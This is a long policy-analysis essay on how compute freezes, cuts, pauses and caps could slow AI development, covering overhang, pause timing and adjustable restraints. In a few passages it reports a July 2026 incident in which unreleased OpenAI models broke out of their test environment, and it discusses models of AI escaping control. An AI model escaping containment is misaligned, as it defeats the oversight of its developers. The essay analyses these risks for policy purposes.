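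Time horizons follow a similar rule. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share nearly the same methods and differ mainly in compute. Over about four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. The gains leveled off slightly for the largest models, and the paper doesn't treat two families as decisive evidence.

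Conversely, halving a company's compute sets it back one doubling, which a frontier company can make up in a few months at the default pace.

### A freeze and a cut

If training compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*, effective compute grows by a factor of *ac*. If capabilities rise with the logarithm of effective compute, holding training compute constant slows progress to ln *a* / ln(*ac*) of its default pace. Cutting training compute once to 1/*m* of its level, then letting it grow normally, delays progress by ln *m* / ln(*ac*) years.

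If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Freezing compute would then leave effective compute growing at about 44% of its previous pace (ln 3 / ln 12). A single 90% cut in compute would set effective compute back by about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 12 years), and a single halving would set it back by a little over three months.

The latest estimate of growth in training compute is slightly higher, at fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, updated November 2026). Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Those that Cunningham and colleagues collected include threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for training as a whole.

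| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Pace left by a freeze | Setback from halving compute | Setback from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 44% | 3.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 5× | 3× | 41% | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 5× | 3.5× | 44% | 2.9 months | 9.7 months |
| 5× | 10× | 59% | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |

The faster AI is advancing, the less a given cut in compute delays it. The ECI gives a similar figure for the delay without any estimate of algorithmic progress. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A tenfold increase in compute comes with a 15-point gain, so losing that gain would delay progress by about 13 months.

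A single cut resembles a pause, because new training runs would produce models no better than the existing ones for most of a year, and capabilities would then rise at the default pace again. Capabilities would still improve slightly during that time, since companies could continue training the models they already had. A freeze acts more like a slowdown, because the delay grows for as long as the freeze lasts. After about 17 months at the rates in the table's third row, a freeze would cause more delay than the 90% cut.

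Freezing a company's budget slows AI progress less than freezing its compute, because chips keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. A company with a fixed budget could therefore raise its compute by about half each year. At the third row's rates, it would progress at 58% of the default pace, compared with 44% if its compute were frozen.

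### Whether better methods need compute

In these calculations, algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. In practice, researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute. If less compute means fewer discoveries, a freeze slows growth in both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the institute that proposed the draft treaty, catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the number of operations (FLOP) in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The experiments often used tiny amounts of compute by today's standards. Those behind the transformer, the design on which nearly all large language models rely, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips.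 Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could test briefly, though sometimes only on many chips at once.

A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. So would a cap of eight H100 chips, half the number that the draft treaty would let people keep outside monitored facilities. Peter Barnett therefore doubts that compute caps alone would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

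The study could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that tests whether a method works at full scale. The catalog also omits companies' secret methods and everything that happens after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to use it sparingly. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

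Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations required has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow the search for better methods, and would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

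Counting discoveries also doesn't show how much they would help someone with little compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, which greatly improves large training runs but helps small ones relatively little. Researchers could have invented it under a strict compute cap but gained little from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They also describe an extreme case in which better methods help only to the extent that there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capabilities would eventually stop rising if compute stopped growing.

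Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reach a similar result in a different way. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress and that new ideas may become harder to find. In their model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Under that assumption, a freeze would slow progress much more than the table suggests. If the third row's rates still apply and doubling research compute doubles the speed at which methods improve, a freeze would leave about 26% of the default pace in the first year, 13% in the second and 9% in the third. A single 90% cut would set progress back by about 10 months at first, and the delay would grow toward 17 months as the missing experiments held back later methods.

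Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown causes a four-year delay for AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time, and a seven-year delay for AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

The events of 2026 don't fit this model well. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about 3.6, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up it found at Anthropic. Either AI models had begun to do enough of the research to speed up progress, or Anthropic had greatly increased the compute it used for experiments.

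### Can AI researchers replace chips?

If AI models can do the work of researchers, a company might make up for a shortage of chips with more research labor. Whether this would work depends on how easily labor can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A larger research staff can find ways to manage with fewer experiments if the elasticity is high, but if it is low, the extra researchers soon can only wait for their results.

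In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labor can substitute for compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so compute would not necessarily hold back automated research. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the best current models, chips may remain the limit however many AI researchers a company has. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

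AI researchers could also look for ways around a compute shortage. They might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, make each experiment more efficient, or switch to methods that need less compute. None of these is certain to work, and researchers would have to rely on them if large experiments were banned.

Anthropic offers some evidence about what happens when research labor grows quickly. METR's finding that the company's rate of progress had roughly doubled rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la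 IA* (2026) reports that METR considered such answers very weak evidence. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli's argument concerns all the compute used for research and development. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. This is consistent with Tadepalli's argument but does not settle the question, because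 compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than in earlier years.

In the model Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI has the same effect as quadrupling the research staff and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. A limit on research compute would therefore remove much of the gain from automation, which is why Tadepalli favors this kind of regulation.

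By the same formula, a 90% cut in research compute would slow software progress to about 35% of its former pace. Four times as much labor would bring it back to 76%. But AI systems that do research need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI did all the research, a 90% cut would remove nine-tenths of both the labor and the experiments, and progress would fall to a tenth of its former pace. Automation would therefore make AI development depend less on people and more on chips.

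### When AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop that raises the default pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers. If AI reached that point, freezing budgets and compute would no longer be enough to slow it down.

In their model, the loop sustains itself if the product of these three quantities is greater than 1:

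- the return to research, or how much faster methods improve as research effort grows;
- the percentage by which one more ECI point raises research effort;
- the number of ECI points that come from a given improvement in methods.

They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8. For the loop to sustain itself, replacing 4.7 with 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

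The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the launch of the company's coding agent in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. In 2026, its engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that figure is accurate, which the authors doubt, it amounts to a productivity gain of only 9% per point. But the authors think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

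A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make AI advance much faster. At 9% per point, the loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or nearly 0.6. Suppose for simplicity that it is 0.5, and that new chips or researchers bring an improvement of 1 unit. The better models then contribute another 0.5 units, which lead to a further 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. AI has doubled the benefit of the original investment, but it cannot maintain the pace without more investment, so a freeze would still slow development more and more as the effects of earlier investment wore off.

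Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much weaker. In September 2026 he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which showed that its agents were 80% reliable only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. A fully autonomous AI researcher would have to string together many tasks over weeks or months. Naam also expects diminishing returns at every step, though he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

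By the arithmetic above, Naam's estimate implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by only 11 to 25%. METR's later findings are hard to reconcile with such a weak loop if AI really caused 80% of a near-doubling at Anthropic, but easier if Tadepalli is right about the role of compute.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also skeptical, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They find that progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

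Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, by contrast, that the feedback may be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. It compares the speed of past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. But compute also grew rapidly in those years, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the added compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the returns to research would be lower if compute were fixed or grew slowly. The case for a runaway loop is therefore weaker under a compute freeze.

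Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Many people attribute that solution to a large swarm of agents. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, replies that extra agents solve many problems faster but add much less to the ability to solve harder ones. The Millennium result suggests that a swarm can solve a very hard problem when a computer can check the answer. Much of AI research has no such check, because testing a new method may require a long and expensive experiment.

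The time each trip around the loop takes also matters. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth can run away toward infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Otherwise, growth could still be faster than exponential. Amodei's waiting period would lengthen each trip.

A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, told Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of what an automated researcher must learn either has never been written down or would require new studies. Collecting it could add several years to an AI takeoff. Forethought's Tom Davidson expects AI to learn from far less data, as humans do, and the market to find a way around the remaining limits. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, so a cut in funding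 would reduce the supply of data as well as chips, though chips take a much larger share of the money.

### Whether investment can keep growing

AI funding forms a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue and attract investors, and that money pays for the compute to train the next models. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and less on current revenue, so the companies could suffer if investors became less optimistic, even while sales were growing.

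AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and Finance.ua put the technology giants' loss of market value at $900 billion. Google, Meta and Amazon were already spending more than their businesses brought in, so they may need outside money to keep raising their investment, and that money is becoming harder to get.

A fall in share prices would take time to affect AI models. Very large data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so many of those due to open in 2027 and 2028 are probably already under construction. Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known data center today. Companies can still cancel or delay such projects, but they have less reason to do so once they have paid for most of the work.

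Even if chip sales stopped growing, the total number of chips would keep rising. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales stayed at their present level and the old chips kept running, the world's AI compute would nearly double in the first year and grow by about half in the second. If sales fell by 90%, total compute would grow by about 9% in the first year, which is close to a freeze.

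Frontier companies could also get more compute by taking it over from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a downturn, they might be able to rent capacity from weaker competitors or businesses that had lost interest in AI.

But growth had begun to slow before the markets fell. The 2.5-fold yearly rise in chip sales was down from about sixfold in 2023. Some of the early growth came from steps the industry can take only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because manufacturers could adapt graphics chips designed for video games and switch existing factories to AI.

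Longer training runs are another source of compute growth that is running out. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers have extended their runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. Without a replacement for this source, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the default pace would drop by about 12%. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, at greater expense.

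Local opposition is another obstacle, and it caused at least 20 American data center projects to collapse in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They also mention that AI investment may eventually outgrow what the economy can support. Neither limit seems likely to stop growth soon. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, and METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

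A weak market could therefore slow AI development considerably without stopping it. If investors kept budgets flat, the simple calculation suggests that development would continue at a little over half the default pace, or more slowly if finding better methods depends on experiments. A legal slowdown could have some of the same effect, because investors might offer less money if they expected slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that, if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue and therefore later investment. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so a restraint could slow AI more than its drafters intended.

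## What happens after a pause, and when to hold one

A pause can also delay AI by less than intended, because developers may catch up after it ends. Critics expect unused computing power to accumulate during a pause and then speed AI through its most dangerous stage. If they are right, the timing of a pause matters as much as its length.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments forbid new frontier training runs for two years but restrict nothing else. Chip factories keep running, and each new generation of chips provides more computation per dollar. Companies open the data centers they were already building, and researchers keep finding better methods through small experiments. When the ban ends, a company can immediately start a training run far larger and more efficient than the last one before the ban. The overhang is the gap between what companies have trained and what they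 could train if the law allowed it.

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, the first run after the ban could use about 300 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. The real figure would probably be lower, because companies that cannot train new models have less reason to buy chips, and chipmakers improve their products partly by making them in large numbers. felipecalerof therefore thinks the overhang might grow more slowly during a restraint lasting years, though not during one lasting six months. But even if chip sales stopped growing, the world's AI compute would nearly triple in two years.

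An overhang also causes trouble before the pause ends. The forbidden training run becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to break the rule, and they gain more by breaking it. Gan finds that under an agreement between two countries, growing compute also shortens the time one side has to respond if the other secretly resumes.

### How much of the delay survives

In *Cruxes for overhang*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause makes every later AI system two years late. In the other, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

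Suppose AI would gain one unit of capability a year without a pause, and a pause lasts from January 2027 to January 2029. The table shows how much the pause delays each capability level if progress then resumes at its old rate, runs at double that rate until it catches up, or jumps immediately to where it would have been without the pause.

| Capability level | Default date | Delay at the old rate | Delay at double speed | Delay after an immediate jump |
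|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | January 2028 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 2 units | January 2029 | 2 years | 1 year | none |
| 3 units | January 2030 | 2 years | 6 months | none |
| 4 units | January 2031 | 2 years | none | none |

If AI development jumps to where it would have been as soon as the pause ends, the pause delays only the models that would have appeared while it lasted. Some of the delay remains for another two years if development instead catches up by running at double speed.

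Gan's model of the 18 months before AI surpasses top human experts falls between the two extremes. Compute keeps growing while the company waits, so a 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only 5.2 months. By the same formula, a two-year pause would delay it by about 12.5 months, roughly half the length of the pause. The first models after the pause would still arrive the full two years late.

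### What decides how far developers catch up

After a pause, developers are less likely to catch up fully than the number of chips suggests. Stein-Perlman asks how good a model developers could have trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 later used. If it would have been much weaker than GPT-4, compute alone is not enough to catch up. Developers also learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if they did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A pause interrupts this learning and holds up new models, which bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data and help with the research itself.

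This argument has become stronger since 2023 because AI models now do much more of the work of building their successors. A paused company would miss out on better research agents but keep the ones it already has. If the law restricted only large training runs, the company could spend two years using those agents to look for better methods.

Unused capacity makes no difference while a restraint stays in force and nobody evades it. A sudden jump happens only if the restraint ends suddenly, for instance because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it out of fear after a foreign breakthrough. Raising the limit gradually avoids such a jump. AI Impacts also points out that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, create no overhang.

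Two common objections to a pause also weaken each other, so they cannot both be entirely true, though both can be partly true. Critics say that a leading company would lose its lead by pausing, and that it would leap ahead afterwards (the overhang problem). The faster the company could return to where it would have been without the pause, the bigger that leap would be, but the less of its lead it would lose.

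### Overhang in other technologies

The same research group later searched the history of other technologies for overhang, where progress stops and then surges as developers exploit what has improved in the meantime. The search suggested that overhang is uncommon. Land speed records were a partial example, but the fast progress did not last, and people had never put much effort into breaking the records.

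Readers proposed a more important example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which largely stopped the great powers from building battleships until it ended in 1936. Aircraft designers kept improving their planes during those years, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly during the Second World War. One reader estimated that the carrier fleet grew about eightfold, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a large one. The navy's total tonnage rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

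The researcher behind the search then looked at tonnage figures for many countries, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. The figures were unreliable, since they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be off by a factor of ten in places. The size of a navy also depends mostly on the international situation. The United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan even without a treaty.

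The naval case is therefore poor evidence of overhang, although better aircraft did make the new carriers more powerful. The lack of clear examples is only modest evidence against overhang, because countries have seldom paused a strategically important technology. Most technologies also depend less than AI does on a single input that gets cheaper as quickly as computing power.

### Total time and time near the danger

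Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) distinguishes the total time before dangerous AI from "crunch time", the period shortly before developers deploy such a system. Extra time is useful at any point, but especially during crunch time, when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones and have better evidence to show governments.

A pause can delay the danger and still shorten crunch time. Suppose that in the table's example the danger begins at 3 units and crunch time is the last unit before it. By default, that unit takes twelve months. If progress runs at double speed after the pause, the danger arrives six months later than it otherwise would, but crunch time lasts only six months. If the danger begins at 4 units, the pause doesn't delay it but still halves crunch time. An immediate jump would skip crunch time if the danger began at 2 units, but would leave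 it unchanged if the danger began at 3 units or more.

Stein-Perlman therefore judged that a coordinated slowdown by all the leading companies would be "great" during crunch time but "bad" in 2023, because the companies would use up their lead too early and be less able to slow down later. Stein-Perlman also thought that a short American moratorium in 2023 would be bad, but that a strong global treaty would be great despite the risk that it would collapse.

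This advice is useful only to people who can recognize crunch time. Stein-Perlman expected to see it coming about a year ahead, when models had nearly dangerous abilities. Readers asked for a list of signs that everybody could agree on in advance, and some thought crunch time had already begun with GPT-4. Amodei's view that researchers could learn very little from the models of 2023 supports Stein-Perlman's judgment about that year. The July 2026 incident looks like the kind of sign he was waiting for. But governments and companies never agreed on which signs would count, so they can still disagree about whether crunch time has started.

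### A pause in which nobody learns anything

In Gan's model, an early pause slightly reduces risk even if safety research achieves nothing. The danger per month is

[*h* + *k* × speed] × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of having the current model, *k* is the danger of each unit of new capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as AI becomes more capable. If safety research achieves nothing, *S* stays at zero.

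Catching up after an early pause lowers the risk, because moving faster leaves the total danger from new capability unchanged but shortens the time in which existing models can do harm.

Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard. At full speed this is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 70%.

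A later pause adds more risk while it lasts, because the model that exists then is more dangerous, but it reduces the risk afterwards by almost the same amount as an earlier one. A 12-month pause that begins 12.8 months into the 18-month period leaves the total risk unchanged, and one that begins later raises it. If the same development takes 36 months at full speed, a pause raises the risk only if it begins after month 30, but an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by just 2.3 percentage points.

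The result depends on the assumption that the danger of new capability rises in proportion to speed. It could rise faster, because people moving very quickly may skip tests or miss warnings. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger from new capability. After the early pause, the company restarts at twice its former speed for the same level of capability and is still about 35% faster at the end. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the extra speed adds about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard, more than the pause saves, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 78%. An overhang can therefore make the same pause slightly helpful or slightly harmful, and nobody has measured which relationship between speed and danger is more accurate.

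### When safety research works

The effects are much larger if researchers use the time well. Gan also considers a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company moves its compute for capability research to safety. The company then follows its original path one year late. Because compute quadruples during the year, capability research needs only an eighth of the company's compute afterwards, compared with half before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

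A government can prevent a catch-up by limiting the share of compute used for capability research after a pause. In a similar scenario where the company pauses six weeks later and then returns to its full share of compute for research, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Most of the pause's benefit remains despite the overhang, but limiting research still helps.

Pausing later can be better than pausing immediately, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time moves to month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both happen, the best time is month 9.2, about halfway through the period. Pausing at that point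 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

Waiting for the best moment gains three points in that case, but waiting too long can lose far more. With the original assumptions, even a pause devoted to safety research raises the risk if it starts after month 16.7. At full speed, three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. A government that recognized the right time a few months late could miss it altogether. The numbers come from one scenario with assumed inputs, but the possible loss from waiting too long should exceed the gain from ideal timing whenever progress and danger both accelerate toward the end.

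### Bostrom's case for pausing late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about living long and well. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die within decades if medicine doesn't improve. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because they would no longer age. Launching it would then increase average life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone were as high as 97%.

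A launch can also wait while researchers make it safer. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if the launch happened today, and suppose that safety research reduces this risk continuously at a rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Every year of waiting makes a launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

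| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If research is very fast, the work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The results also depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year increases from nothing to 29 years.

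Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to progress very quickly for the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Progress then stays fast for about a year before slowing down. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many combinations of risk and research speed, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI is ready. In some cases, developers should also reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would.

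This conflicts with Gan's preference for pausing early, partly because the two models differ on how dangerous the wait is. In Bostrom's main model, a finished but undeployed system adds no danger, and people die only of the usual causes. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best wait becomes only modestly shorter. In Gan's model, an advanced system could escape human control at any time, so keeping one for a year is dangerous. The July 2026 incident supports Gan's assumption, since the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment were unreleased. A late pause makes sense only if developers can contain the system they are studying.

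### What the life-expectancy calculation leaves out

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, was shocked by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that those generations' interests matter enormously. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and leaves the wider question for later, but whether future generations count largely determines how long a wait is justified. If a disaster would also prevent all future lives, reducing its probability is worth a much longer wait.

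Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a large chance of dying soon in return for a chance to live for centuries. Bostrom's more cautious versions allow for some risk aversion and lengthen many of the waits, but they aren't based on asking people what they want. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42, yet hardly anyone would consider it a good plan. The 97% threshold also depends on the most optimistic assumption in the calculation. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no improvement in quality of life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

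Bostrom's results help rebut the claim that waiting has no downside, though he does not treat them as a policy recommendation. They also show that a person who cares only about people alive today might reasonably want a delay of several years if the risk is high.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing AI's benefits. Several concern familiar worries about overhang, surveillance, rivals and a pause that never ends. Others are less obvious:

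- An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.
- The world would spend longer exposed to dangers from existing AI, or from other sources, that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to those who gave them.
- A campaign could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify the competition.
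- Public debate could become so polarized that companies close ranks and safety researchers lose influence.
- A pause could last until dangerous models run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control them.

Critics reply that much of the list describes a failed or badly designed pause. A ban that also covered chips and research would build up much less overhang, and a pause with no fixed end would continue until people agreed it was safe to resume. Today's models would also stay in use, so society could keep adapting to them.

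These replies help campaigners who can choose how a pause is designed. But campaigners rarely write the final law, and a demand for a strict global ban could produce a weak national one with a military exemption. Bostrom's list is therefore a better argument against some kinds of pause than against every pause. The risk from consumer hardware is harder to answer, because it grows even during a well-run pause unless the pause also stops chips and methods from improving.

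Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. In the first, a leading company uses some of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He finds it relatively attractive but notes that leading companies are currently only a few months ahead. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarization and unnecessary extension. An international ban could avoid some of the military problems but would be the most likely to become permanent. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

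### Brakes that governments can adjust

All these calculations depend on knowing roughly where the danger is. felipecalerof thinks people may not recognize the critical period even while they are in it, and sees this as a reason to prefer adjustable restraints to a single pause. A pause that starts too early provides little evidence about where the critical period begins. If the pause is too short, it ends before that period, and AI may then pass through it faster than it would have without a pause, because of the overhang. Adjustable restraints can start light, tighten as warning signs appear, and stay in force throughout the critical period.

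Under the proposal, governments would cap the total compute each frontier company uses for research and development in a year, tax compute use just below that cap at a rising rate, and cap the size of the largest training runs. Companies could earn a higher research cap by showing that they can safely handle faster progress. The restrictions cover the experiments that produce better methods as well as the final training runs. They also allow some progress, which reduces the overhang.

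A policy of adjusting the pace of AI development can include a pause. For example, governments might slow development as it approaches the critical period, stop it for a while, and then let capabilities rise slowly.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch fairly soon if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed launch date. The tests in his model are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk of disaster from a 20% risk, but they still improve the average outcome.

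Adjustable brakes work only if somebody adjusts them in time. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI's time horizon could double while a regulator was consulting on a new limit. felipecalerof suggests triggers that tighten the limits automatically, or a schedule that takes effect unless officials override it. Either would save time, but governments would still have to choose the triggers or the schedule before they knew where the danger was. Officials could also loosen the limits under pressure from companies, without the public attention that ending a pause would attract.

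felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could still be right if harm appears suddenly, if there are no reliable warning signs, if safety research does not become much more productive near the danger, or if the necessary work would take too long even at a slow pace. Kokotajlo and the drafters of the 2025 treaty believe that several of these conditions already hold. For them, a brake that waits for warning signs would tighten too late.

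## How long restraint can hold against rivals and cheaper methods

A restraint on AI development can lose its effect while still in force. Developers it doesn't cover keep working and may overtake those who comply, and better methods let everyone do more with the compute the restraint still allows.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Suppose a law caps the compute used in a training run, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third each year. After one year, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken three times as much compute at the start, and after five years, 243 times as much. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security notes that reaching any given level takes less and less compute, even though advancing the frontier takes more.

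The formula for how long a cap lasts is the same as the one for the delay from a spending limit. If the cap starts at 1/*m* of the compute that a dangerous model would need, and that need falls by a factor of *a* each year, the cap lasts ln *m* / ln *a* years. The table uses three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress: 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, threefold for pretraining and tenfold for training as a whole.

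| How far the cap starts below the dangerous level | Need falls 1.5-fold a year | Need falls threefold a year | Need falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
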